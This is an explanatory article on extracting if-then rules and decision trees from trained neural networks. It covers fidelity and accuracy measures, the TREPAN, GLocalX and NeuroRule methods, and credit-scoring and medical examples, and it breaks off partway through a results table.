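# Explaining neural networks with small sets of rules, and what the rules leave out

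## Networks, rules and the measurement of fidelity

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numerical settings until most of its answers are right. Even when the trained network answers very well, its users may have no idea why it gives the answers it does. One response is rule extraction, which produces a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree meant to describe how the network behaves on all its inputs. Researchers disagree about whether anything so short can describe a network, and about how to tell whether it does.

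Rule extraction from neural networks predates the current interest in explaining AI. In the late 1980s Gallant proposed using a network as the knowledge base of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, normally using rules written by hand. To explain the system's inferences, he added a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple network. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) treats that routine as the origin of the field, and *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) also dates the first method to 1988. The 2023 review covers 89 papers and shows that research was busy in the 1990s, then declined, and has revived in recent years.

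### What a network computes

An ordinary feedforward network computes in one direction, through layers of simple units. The first layer holds the input, which consists of the features of one case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, expressed as numbers. Every unit in the next layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a fixed function, for example one that squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. Each unit outputs one number, and these numbers are the input to the next layer. If the task is to sort cases into classes, the last layer commonly has one unit per class, and the network's output is the class whose unit has the largest number. Training changes the weights and constants a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the error on examples with known answers.

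Neural networks had a poor reputation among people who wanted to learn something from their data. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) attributes this to long training times and to models that nobody could understand. A single unit, though, is easy to understand. Craven and Shavlik give an example with five on/off inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. It outputs yes when the total of the constant and the weights of the active inputs is above zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever inputs 3 and 4 are, so the unit outputs yes. This is one rule, and two more complete the description: the unit also outputs yes when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on, and when inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off. Input 4 is in none of the rules because its weight is zero.

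This kind of reading fails on a whole network, partly because there are so many weights. Craven and Shavlik put the number at hundreds or thousands for a typical network of their day, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) later called millions "not uncommon". Hidden layers, which sit between input and output, are perhaps the greater difficulty because they can make the effect of one feature depend on the values of others. For example, a small network can learn to output yes when exactly one of two switches is on. Whether turning on the first switch counts for or against a yes then depends on whether the second is on.

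The hidden units usually don't help either, because what they compute seldom matches a concept that a doctor or banker has a word for. A feature that matters to the problem tends to appear as a pattern across many hidden units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. This is called a distributed representation. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, contrasts it with the Bayesian network, a probabilistic model whose nodes usually stand for named features of the problem and whose links stand for known dependencies among them.

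Anyone who has a network's weights can follow the arithmetic from input to answer, to any number of decimal places, but a record of several million multiplications is not what people mean by a reason.

### Rules, trees and surrogates

A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the output is this". A condition may be an on/off fact (the patient smokes) or a range (age above 60), and an ordinary rule applies only when all its conditions hold. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs it applies to. A rule set is a collection of rules with a default output for inputs that no rule covers. If rules with different outputs can apply to the same input, the set also needs an order of priority. The examples below don't need one because every rule outputs "yes" and the default is "no".

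A decision tree applies a series of tests, starting at the top. The result of each test determines which branch to follow, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Each path from top to leaf is a rule whose conditions are the test results along the way, so any decision tree can become a rule set with one rule per leaf.

Some methods allow a more compact form, the m-of-n rule, which applies when at least m of its n listed conditions hold. For example, the three rules for Craven and Shavlik's unit can be combined into one that requires input 1 to be on and at least two of "input 2 is on", "input 3 is on" and "input 5 is off" to hold. An earlier paper by Craven and Shavlik, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, puts m-of-n tests at the branching points of a decision tree. Any such test can be written as ordinary rules, but the m-of-n form can be much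 shorter. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list other forms, including oblique rules, whose conditions are inequalities on weighted sums of features, and fuzzy rules, with conditions such as "X is high".

A rule set or tree made to imitate a network is one kind of surrogate, a simple model trained or built to imitate a more complex one. Craven defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that is comprehensible and closely approximates the network's predictions. The second requirement depends on which inputs the description is meant to cover. A global explanation is meant to hold for all of the network's inputs, and a local explanation for one output or a small neighbourhood of inputs. Ras and colleagues observe that local explanations are more faithful, which is expected because they have to match the network on fewer inputs. Craven and Shavlik used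 the terms differently in 1997, with "global" for methods that describe the network as a whole and "local" for methods that describe single units.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

The usual way to judge a rule set is to run it and the network on the same cases and count how often they agree. Zhou's notation makes the definitions exact. Let X be the set of test inputs, f_N(x) the network's output on input x, f_R(x) the output of the rules, and h(x) the correct answer. Then

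fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network, and accuracy is the share on which they give the correct answer. Rules that match all of the network's answers, including its mistakes, have a fidelity of 100%. Correcting one of those mistakes raises accuracy but lowers fidelity, so the two aims can conflict.

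Fidelity and accuracy are two of the four criteria in a framework that Zhou called the prevailing one in 2004. The third is consistency, which means that if the network is trained again from scratch, the rules extracted from it should classify the test cases as the old rules did. The fourth is comprehensibility. Nobody has a direct measure of how well a person understands a rule set, so researchers count the rules and the conditions in each rule instead.

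For trees, Craven and Shavlik counted the branching points and the symbols in the tests, with an m-of-n test counting as n symbols. They acknowledged that comprehensibility is "problematic to measure" and that they were using syntactic complexity as a proxy. The proxy is crude because it gives "at least 3 of these 5" and "all 5 of these" the same score and ignores whether the reader knows what the conditions mean.

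### A unit with five inputs

A single unit with five on/off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a constant of −2.5 shows how these quantities change together. The unit outputs yes when at least three inputs are on, so it is a majority vote. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of inputs, all assumed to be equally likely. The unit outputs yes for 16 of them: ten with exactly three inputs on, five with four on, and one with all five on.

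A rule set containing only the default "no" agrees with the unit on the other 16, so its fidelity is 50%. Suppose the rule "if input 1 is on, yes" is added. Of the 16 combinations with input 1 on, the unit outputs yes when at least two of the remaining four inputs are on, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 cases. Of the 16 with input 1 off, it outputs no when at most two of the remaining four are on, which happens in 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 cases. The rule set now agrees with the unit on 22 of 32 combinations, a fidelity of 68.75%.

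No single ordinary rule does better. A rule requiring inputs 1 and 2 to be on also matches the unit on 22 of the 32 input patterns. A rule requiring inputs 1, 2 and 3 matches it on only 20. That rule is always right where it applies, but it covers only 4 patterns, and the default gets the other 12 yes cases wrong.

Matching the unit on more than 22 input patterns requires more rules. One option is a set of three rules, one for each pair among inputs 1 to 3, each giving yes when both inputs in its pair are on. These rules wrongly give yes for the three patterns in which exactly two of the first three inputs are on and inputs 4 and 5 are both off. They wrongly give no for the three patterns in which exactly one of the first three is on and inputs 4 and 5 are both on. The rules agree with the unit on the other 26 of the 32 patterns, or 81.25%.

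To match the vote perfectly, ordinary rules must cover every trio of inputs that can produce a yes. Five inputs form ten trios, so this takes ten rules with three conditions each. A single m-of-n rule, "yes if at least 3 of these 5 are on", is equivalent to all ten together.

| Rule set (default "no") | Rules | Conditions in all | Inputs in agreement | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 0 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
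| Input 1 is on | 1 | 1 | 22 of 32 | 68.75% |
| Each pair among inputs 1 to 3 | 3 | 6 | 26 of 32 | 81.25% |
| Each trio among inputs 1 to 5 | 10 | 30 | 32 of 32 | 100% |
| At least 3 of the 5 inputs | 1 | 5 | 32 of 32 | 100% |

For a fixed kind of rule, the fidelity of the best rule set rises with its size, although a badly chosen addition may gain nothing or do harm, as happened with the longer single rules. Craven and Shavlik point out that a network whose inputs and outputs are all discrete always has an exact rule set, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. The obstacle in such cases is the length of that set, and a shorter one can leave out something important. The three pair rules agree with the unit more than four times in five, yet they omit inputs 4 and 5, which the unit weights exactly as heavily as the others.

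The size of a rule set depends just as much on the kind of rule allowed, so a network can be too complex for a short set of one kind but not of another. The last two rows of the table describe the same behaviour without error, but one uses thirty conditions and the other five. A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs 19 branching points, while a tree with m-of-n tests needs one. For a majority vote among 21 inputs, there are 352,716 ordinary rules, but "at least 11 of these 21" is still a single rule. The m-of-n form is short here because the unit counts its inputs. If a network instead outputs yes when an odd number of its five inputs is on, the 3-of-5 rule matches it on only 22 of the 32 input combinations, and an exact list of ordinary rules needs sixteen rules of five conditions each.

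All these percentages also assume that the 32 input combinations are equally likely. If each input is instead on 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority unit outputs "yes" in about 99.1% of cases. A rule set with no rules and a default of "yes" then has the same fidelity. A fidelity figure therefore means little without knowing which inputs it was measured on and how well a constant answer would score on them.

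### Query-based, unit-based and mixed methods

A network of realistic size has too many possible inputs to list them all, as one can with 32, so researchers have devised methods that find good rules without a complete list. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) divides these methods by how much of the network they use, and its division has become standard. Query-based methods ("pedagogical" in the survey) learn rules from the network's answers alone. Unit-based methods ("decompositional") extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules that run from the network's inputs to its outputs. Mixed methods ("eclectic") use some knowledge of the architecture or weights to assist an algorithm that learns rules relating inputs directly to outputs. The borders between these classes are not always sharp. Zhou places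 Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis in the first class, whose rules map inputs directly to outputs, but the method passes ranges of values through the network's layers, which requires access to the weights. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, the survey also compared methods by the form of their rules, the quality of those rules, the computation needed to extract them, and the requirements for the network's design and training.

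## The case for explaining a network with a few rules

People who extract rules want a description of the network that a person can apply by hand and argue with. Many of their examples come from credit scoring, in which a lender sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, print a rule set extracted from a network that had learned from a large Benelux lender's data, 3,123 cases with 33 inputs each. The rules class an applicant as a bad risk if the applicant's savings account holds €12.40 or less and at least one of these descriptions fits:

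1. The loan is for cash and runs for more than 12 months, and the applicant has been a client for three years or less.
2. The loan is for cash and runs for more than 12 months, and the applicant owns no property.
3. The loan is for cash, and the applicant has been a client for three years or less, owns no property and has an income above €719.
4. The loan is for a second-hand car, and the applicant has been a client for three years or less, owns no property and has an income above €719.
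5. The applicant belongs to an economic sector labelled "Sector C".

The rules classify everyone else as a good risk. They use only seven of the 33 inputs, and a clerk could apply them in a minute or two. The clerk could also see what holds for every applicant, for example that nobody with more than €12.40 in savings is classified as a bad risk.

A credit expert would probably question the third and fourth rules. If two new clients from outside Sector C each want cash for 12 months and have no property or savings, the rules rate the one with an income of €700 a good risk and the one with €800 a bad risk. The expert may know of a reason why a higher income should count against someone here, or may suspect a fault. Either way, the rules show the expert which condition to ask about, which the network's weights do not, and the expert can then run both applicants through the network to see whether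 it rates them as the rules do.

A ranking of the most important inputs is easier to read than a network's weights, but it doesn't show how the inputs combine. In *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021) extracted rules from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that decide jointly, which predicted personality traits from the bank transactions of 6,408 people in the United States. According to the rules, the forest labels people highly conscientious if more than 0.4% of their transactions go through Square Cash, a payment app, and more than 0.3% are for beauty products. App users who buy fewer beauty products can still get the label if more than 0.8% of their money goes on clothing and accessories. A ranking could list all three categories without showing that clothing spending can substitute for beauty purchases.

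### What people want the rules for

The best-known story in this literature is about whether to approve a network for use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.77. A separate program that learned rules from the same kind of data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A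 model that sent them home because of this pattern would have endangered them.

The project rejected the networks and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its designers could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthmatics, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

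Supporters of rule extraction often cite the case, but the researchers didn't extract any rules from a network. They inferred that the networks must have learned whatever the rule learner had. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that a later readable model, trained on the same patients, showed that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower risk. Neither pattern was in the original rules. Those rules exposed one dangerous pattern, but they were not a full list of what the network had learned.

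Rules can also help debug a model already in use by showing its owner which inputs to watch. The app Square Cash appears in Ramon and colleagues' rules for all five personality traits they studied. They point out that such an app may start with a narrow group of users and later spread to everyone, and using it would then no longer distinguish one personality from another.

Researchers can also use the same rules to form hypotheses about the subject itself. Ramon and colleagues use them to suggest why people with different personalities would choose different payment apps, a hypothesis psychologists could test with their usual methods. Craven and Shavlik made the general point in the 1990s that a learning system may find relationships whose importance no one had recognised, but scientists can examine them only if its results are readable.

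Some users want proof that a network has a certain property. Thrun uses validity interval analysis for this in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. The method checks whole ranges of values, so a rule that passes holds for every input in the range, including untested ones. Craven and Shavlik note that the method can verify an m-of-n rule against a network, but that Thrun had no procedure for finding a short set of such rules. Proving things about the rules themselves is much easier. Mues and colleagues turned the lender's five rules into a table of 14 columns, each describing a different group of applicants, and could see that every applicant falls under exactly one column. This proves nothing about the network unless the table and the network agree on every applicant.

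Finally, a lender may discard the network and use the rules instead. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2001) proposed building expert systems for credit from extracted rules laid out as a decision table. A program can work through such a table and ask only the questions that matter for each applicant. In one of Mues and colleagues' examples, it reaches a decision after asking four of the seven questions. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) adds that experts can edit rules directly to remove a bias or add a constraint. This is an advantage only when the rules replace the network, because editing a description of a network doesn't change the network itself.

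### One account for all cases

Many current tools explain one output at a time. Kodavanti and colleagues discuss two of the most popular, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to a single input, records how they affect the output, and fits a simple formula that holds only near that input. SHAP divides the credit for a single output among the input features. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a credit applicant who would have been approved if they were 50 or younger. The applicant learns why the application failed, but not how the lender treats older people in general.

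Kodavanti and colleagues argue that a doctor also needs auditable rules that stay the same across the whole patient population. Collecting many local explanations is a poor substitute for such rules if the explanations have little in common. When Ramon and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for people whom their forest had labelled highly neurotic, 91.1% of the explanations were unique. Two women in the sample fell under the same global rule, which combined low use of Square Cash, a modest average transaction and little spending on clothing. The local explanation for one listed petrol stations, Square Cash and taxis, while the other's listed average transaction, clothing, fast food and public transport.

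A global rule set also predicts how the model will treat people it has not yet been applied to. Ramon and colleagues therefore measured fidelity on people they had kept out of the fitting. Otherwise, a table listing the forest's output for each known person would get a perfect score but couldn't predict the output for anyone else.

These predictions were often wrong. The neuroticism rules found only 59% of the held-out people whom the forest labelled highly neurotic, and a third of the people the rules picked out did not have that label. Ramon and colleagues warn that someone who changes their spending to escape a rule may keep the label, because the forest can also assign it based on combinations that the rules omit. They recommend using global and local explanations together. That seems right, because someone contesting a decision needs to know what determined it, and a rule that is usually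 true of the model may not be true of their case.

### What regulators ask for

Banking regulation has long favoured readable models, mostly by encouraging them rather than requiring them. Van Gestel, Baesens and colleagues, in *Linear and non-linear credit scoring by combining logistic regression*, report that Basel II, an international accord on bank capital, encourages banks to build rating models that are both predictive and easy to interpret. Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2007), in *Comprehensible Credit Scoring Models Using Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, call comprehensibility a key requirement in medical diagnosis and credit scoring, and "even a regulatory recommendation".

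European Union law does impose duties to explain, and Ramon and colleagues cite three laws, two of which were still drafts in 2021. The General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to requiring a general account of a model. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. It held that the customer must be able to understand the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. But it also suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and a local explanation can do that.

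The other two laws are further from requiring a global explanation. Ramon and colleagues quote a passage of the Digital Services Act under which people who see an online advertisement should get an explanation of the logic that selected it for them. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, people seriously affected by certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

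None of these provisions requires a rule set covering a model's whole behaviour. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends that firms extract a global decision tree every week for compliance records and possible inspection by regulators. This is advice on good practice, and a firm could follow it without meeting its duty to any particular customer.

### When the network is wrong

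The purposes above conflict when the network makes mistakes. Zhou came to this problem because he and two colleagues had a method that produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another. It was unclear which a user should prefer.

Zhou's argument starts from the definitions of fidelity and accuracy. If the network gets a new test case t wrong, then f_N(t) ≠ h(t). In a yes-or-no task, the rules must either copy the network's answer and lose accuracy or give the correct answer and lose fidelity. Rules that are more accurate than the network must therefore disagree with it on at least one case. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

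Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 cases. A perfect copy is also right on 90. Rules that correct four of its mistakes and otherwise agree with it have an accuracy of 94% and a fidelity of 96%, and rules that are always right have a fidelity of 90%. The dilemma between accuracy and fidelity can therefore explain a loss of fidelity no larger than the network's error rate. If a rule set agrees with this network on only 75 cases, the network is right on at least 15 of the 25 where they disagree. The rules are wrong on those cases, which improves neither accuracy nor fidelity.

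Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two aims. The goal of rule extraction *using* neural networks is an accurate model that people can read, and the network is a tool for getting one. These rules should be judged on accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, but not on fidelity to the network. The goal of rule extraction *for* neural networks is to understand the network itself, so fidelity should replace accuracy as a criterion. Rules that outperform the network are even undesirable here, because they do not describe how it works.

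The distinction between accuracy and fidelity to the network still matters for recent work. Kodavanti and colleagues fitted rule sets to the answers of networks trained on medical data, then tested both on patients with unusually high or low measurements. In one breast cancer test, the network was right on 75.9% of these cases and the rules on 90.9%, averaged over ten runs, so the two disagreed on at least 15% of the cases. The rules look like the better diagnostic tool for such patients, but as a description of the network they would mislead a doctor who was deciding whether to trust it, because they leave out many of its errors. High fidelity does not ensure accuracy either. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

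Most of these purposes fall clearly on one side of Zhou's distinction. A lender who replaces a network with rules is using the network to obtain those rules, and should judge them by how well they predict repayment. The lender could also train a readable model from the start. Approval and debugging concern the network that will run, so they need fidelity. Fidelity matters most for proof, because a single input on which the rules and the network differ can break a guarantee. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a network that classifies the points of a graph. It uses fidelity as its central measure because extraction doesn't change the network's accuracy.

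When the rules are used to learn about a domain, it is harder to say whether accuracy or faithfulness to the network matters more. A psychologist mainly wants patterns that are true of people, so accuracy matters more. But to learn what the network found that other methods missed, the psychologist first needs rules that are faithful to the network, and then has to check separately whether the pattern is real.

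## Rules learned from the network's answers

The simplest query-based method takes an existing dataset, replaces the correct answers with the network's, and runs an ordinary tree-learning program on the result. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for asking logical queries about a model's decisions, uses this method to build a global surrogate. It fits a tree of depth three, with at most eight leaves, to a network's answers on the network's training data.

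A network gives an answer for any input, not only for the cases in a dataset. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, an algorithm that also uses the network's answers to inputs outside the dataset. It is now a historical method, but researchers still test new ones against it.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN begins with the network's training examples, each labelled with the network's answer, and a tree that is a single leaf. It then replaces leaves with tests, one at a time. Most tree learners of the period finished one branch before starting on the next. TREPAN always expands the leaf n with the largest value of

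f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that reach n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. The product is the estimated share of all inputs that reach n and on which the tree disagrees with the network. Suppose one leaf receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them, while another receives 10% and agrees on 70%. The larger leaf scores 0.04 and the smaller one 0.03, so TREPAN expands the larger leaf, even though it agrees with the network more often.

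To choose a test for that leaf, TREPAN collects at least 1,000 cases that satisfy every condition on the path from the top of the tree. It uses the training examples that reach the leaf, invents the rest, and uses the network to label the invented cases. It then finds the single condition with the highest gain ratio, a standard measure of how well a test separates the classes.

TREPAN starts an m-of-n test with that condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one with each addition. For example, "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". The search is greedy, meaning it takes the step that looks best at the time and never goes back.

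This search easily finds the rule for the earlier example, a majority vote among five on/off inputs. If all input combinations are equally likely, a test of one input has a gain ratio of 0.10. Adding conditions one at a time raises it to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.47, and then to 1 at "3 of 5", which matches the unit perfectly. The search fails on a network that outputs yes when an odd number of the five inputs is on. Any test on four or fewer of those inputs leaves two groups of cases that are each half yes and half no, so its gain ratio is zero and all first steps score the same.

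TREPAN does not split a leaf if the network gives nearly all the cases there the same answer. To check this, it draws more cases until there is about 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases at that leaf share one answer. The tree stops growing when no leaf is worth expanding or when it reaches the user's size limit. Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15 tests, the number in a complete two-way tree of depth four.

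### What the invented cases add and assume

A tree learned from data alone runs short of cases as it grows, because each test divides the cases left by the previous one. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease dataset has 303 patients, of whom about 273 were available for training at a time. After four even splits, only 17 are left at each node, and a test chosen from so few may depend a good deal on chance. TREPAN has at least 1,000 cases at every node, however deep, but the additional cases carry information only about the network and nothing new about heart disease.

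TREPAN invents a case by drawing a value for each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path. It uses the observed frequencies for discrete features and a smoothed version of the observed values for continuous ones. This treats the features as independent once the path conditions hold, but they seldom are. Suppose half the people in a dataset are under 30 and 30% receive a pension, but nobody under 30 does. Independent draws would make 15% of the invented people pensioners under 30.

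The network also gives answers for these impossible people, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests to reproduce those answers. A complete description of the network would have to include them. But a user who wants to know how the network treats real applicants gets a worse tree, because fewer tests are left for those applicants.

### The 1995 results

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks. The first was diagnosing heart disease, and the second was predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, with the most predictive vote removed to make the task harder. The third was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, and the fourth was recognising DNA regions that code for proteins. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik also ran C4.5, a standard program that learns trees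 directly from the data. All the figures below are for cases they held back from training.

| Task | Features | Cases | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests: TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
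| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. They also had fewer tests. But an m-of-n test lists several conditions, and when Craven and Shavlik counted those, the extracted trees had more conditions than the C4.5 trees on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, protein coding, the extracted tree had 36 conditions and the C4.5 tree had 155.

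Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, which makes the fidelity column hard to judge. Two accurate models will agree on many cases even if neither learned from the other. On the voting data, the network was right on 92.2% of cases and the C4.5 tree, which had no access to the network, was right on 89.2%, so the two must have agreed on between 81.4% and 97% of cases. Without the exact figure, readers can't tell how much of an improvement TREPAN's 95.9% is.

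The promoter task had the lowest fidelity, and it shows what a figure of this kind can hide. The task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of cases on which only the network is right, and b the share on which only the tree is. They disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network's accuracy is 3.0 points higher, so

a + b = 14.3 and a − b = 3.0

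which gives a of about 8.7% and b of about 5.7%. Both are right on about 82% of cases and both are wrong on the remaining 3.7% or so.

On the promoter data, the network is wrong on 9.4% of the cases, and the tree reproduces only about four in ten of those errors. Anyone using the tree to find the network's errors would miss most of them and would find others that the network does not make. On the voting data, the same calculation gives about 83%, roughly double the share, though fidelity is only ten points higher. Zhou's dilemma cannot explain all the disagreement on promoters, because the tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of the cases, which is more than the network's total error rate.

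### Merging local rules: GLocalX

TREPAN starts with the whole input space and divides it into smaller and smaller parts. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, work upwards from local explanations. They assume that a model's behaviour near any one input is simple enough for a rule to capture, and that similar rules can be combined into more general ones. Their local rules come from an earlier method, LORE, which generates inputs close to the one being explained, fits a decision tree to the model's answers on them, and turns the branch that the original input follows into a rule. On a dataset about income, they started with one rule for each person explained, more than 6,800 in total.

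GLocalX starts with each local rule as its own rule set and merges the sets in pairs. The similarity of two sets is the number of cases that both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. GLocalX merges the most similar pair and checks the result with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that here rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. If the merged set scores no worse than the two separate sets, it replaces them. Otherwise GLocalX tries the next most similar pair, and stops when no merger passes the check.

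GLocalX joins two rules if they have the same output. It widens their conditions to cover the cases of both, and drops any condition on a feature that only one rule mentions. In Setzu and colleagues' example, one rule denies a loan to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another denies it to anyone aged 40 or over. The joined rule denies it to anyone aged 40 or over.

If two rules give different outputs for the same case, GLocalX keeps the rule with higher fidelity unchanged and narrows the other until they no longer overlap. It narrows the rule one feature at a time, which removes more than the overlap. Suppose the higher-fidelity rule denies loans to people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and the other accepts people aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. GLocalX restricts the accepting rule to people aged 20 to 24 who ask for more than 8,000 but less than 10,000. Before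 the cut, only the accepting rule covered a 40-year-old who asks for 9,000, and after it neither rule does.

Finally, GLocalX discards the rules with the lowest fidelity. When several of the remaining rules cover a case, it uses the most accurate one, and when none does, it gives the majority answer.

Setzu and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and on others that predict a risk score for reoffending. The table compares GLocalX with rule sets and trees that other programs learned from the networks' answers, and with the local rules simply pooled. The program CPAR learns rules directly from labelled data.

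| Rule set | Income: fidelity | Income: rules | Reoffending: fidelity | Reoffending: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 91.2% | 5 | 75.9% | 3 |
| GLocalX without real cases | 88.0% | 10 | 75.6% | 6 |
| CPAR | 92.9% | 100 | 82.1% | 69 |
| Decision tree | 91.7% | 1,068 | 78.9% | 1,014 |
| Decision tree, depth at most 4 | 90.8% | 28 | 78.0% | 30 |
| All local rules together | 88.0% | 6,838 | 62.7% | 1,515 |

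On the income data, five rules with six conditions each did almost as well as a tree with more than a thousand. On the reoffending data, GLocalX scored six points lower than CPAR but used three rules instead of 69. The sizes given for the shallow trees seem too large, because a tree of depth four with two-way tests has at most 16 leaves and so at most 16 rules. Perhaps the count includes the branching points. If so, GLocalX's size advantage over a shallow tree is smaller than it looks.

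A more serious doubt about the income figures is that the 6,838 pooled rules and the ten rules that GLocalX produced without real cases may both give practically everyone the majority answer. That would explain why such different rule sets have the same fidelity, 88.0%. Their fidelities also match to three decimal places for the random forest and the support vector machine, another kind of classifier, that Setzu and colleagues trained on these data. Setzu and colleagues don't report the fidelity of a constant answer, but if it is 88%, the five rules improve on it by about three points.

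Adding rules did not reliably raise fidelity. When Setzu and colleagues varied how many rules they discarded, a set of 53 rules matched the income network on 87.2% of cases, ten rules matched it on 91.1%, and three on 90.9%. They suggest that because GLocalX checks each merger on a small batch of cases, it accepts poor rules that happen to do well on that batch.

Widening rules is risky because a joined rule can cover a region where nobody checked the model's behaviour. If one rule applies to ages 20 to 30 and another to ages 40 to 50, GLocalX joins them into a rule for ages 20 to 50. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *CFIRE*. Their method finds combinations of features that local explanations often mark as important together. Using those features, it draws the smallest box around cases with the same answer, then picks a small number of boxes that together cover the cases.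 They ran it on 700 models, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because equally accurate models can differ in how easy they are to explain. They report finding suitable rules for nearly all of them.

*Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) calls it an open question whether global models assembled from local explanations are better classifiers than readable models learned directly from the data. TREPAN's trees did outperform directly learned models in 1995, though on small datasets and against one of the standard learners of the time.

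### Evolving rule sets: NeuroRule

Kodavanti and colleagues' method, NeuroRule, searches for rules by artificial evolution. It keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by the share of cases on which its answer matches the network's. Over 200 generations, it produces new rule sets by recombining rules from the better ones and making random changes, such as moving a threshold, deleting a condition or reordering the rules. It discards any change that creates a contradiction, such as "under 20 and over 30".

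A rule's condition may compare two features with each other or raise a feature to a power. Each rule also has a coefficient. When several rules apply to a case, the program adds up their coefficients for each output and chooses the output with the largest total. A reader therefore can't tell the answer from one rule without checking which others apply.

With agreement as the only aim, the rule sets grew far too long to read. Kodavanti and colleagues then added a second aim, to keep the total number of conditions low. The search now favours rule sets that no other rule set beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. They tested both versions on networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, trained on three medical datasets. The table gives averages over ten runs. In these runs, the networks were trained and tested on separate groups of patients whose measurements all lay in the middle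 80% of the range.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Rules, agreement only: accuracy | Conditions | Rules, agreement and size: accuracy | Conditions | Possible fidelity of the short rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100.0% | 94.7% | 38.6 | 94.7% | 1.5 | 94.7% |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% | 132.4 | 89.3% | 7.0 | 78.1–99.5% |
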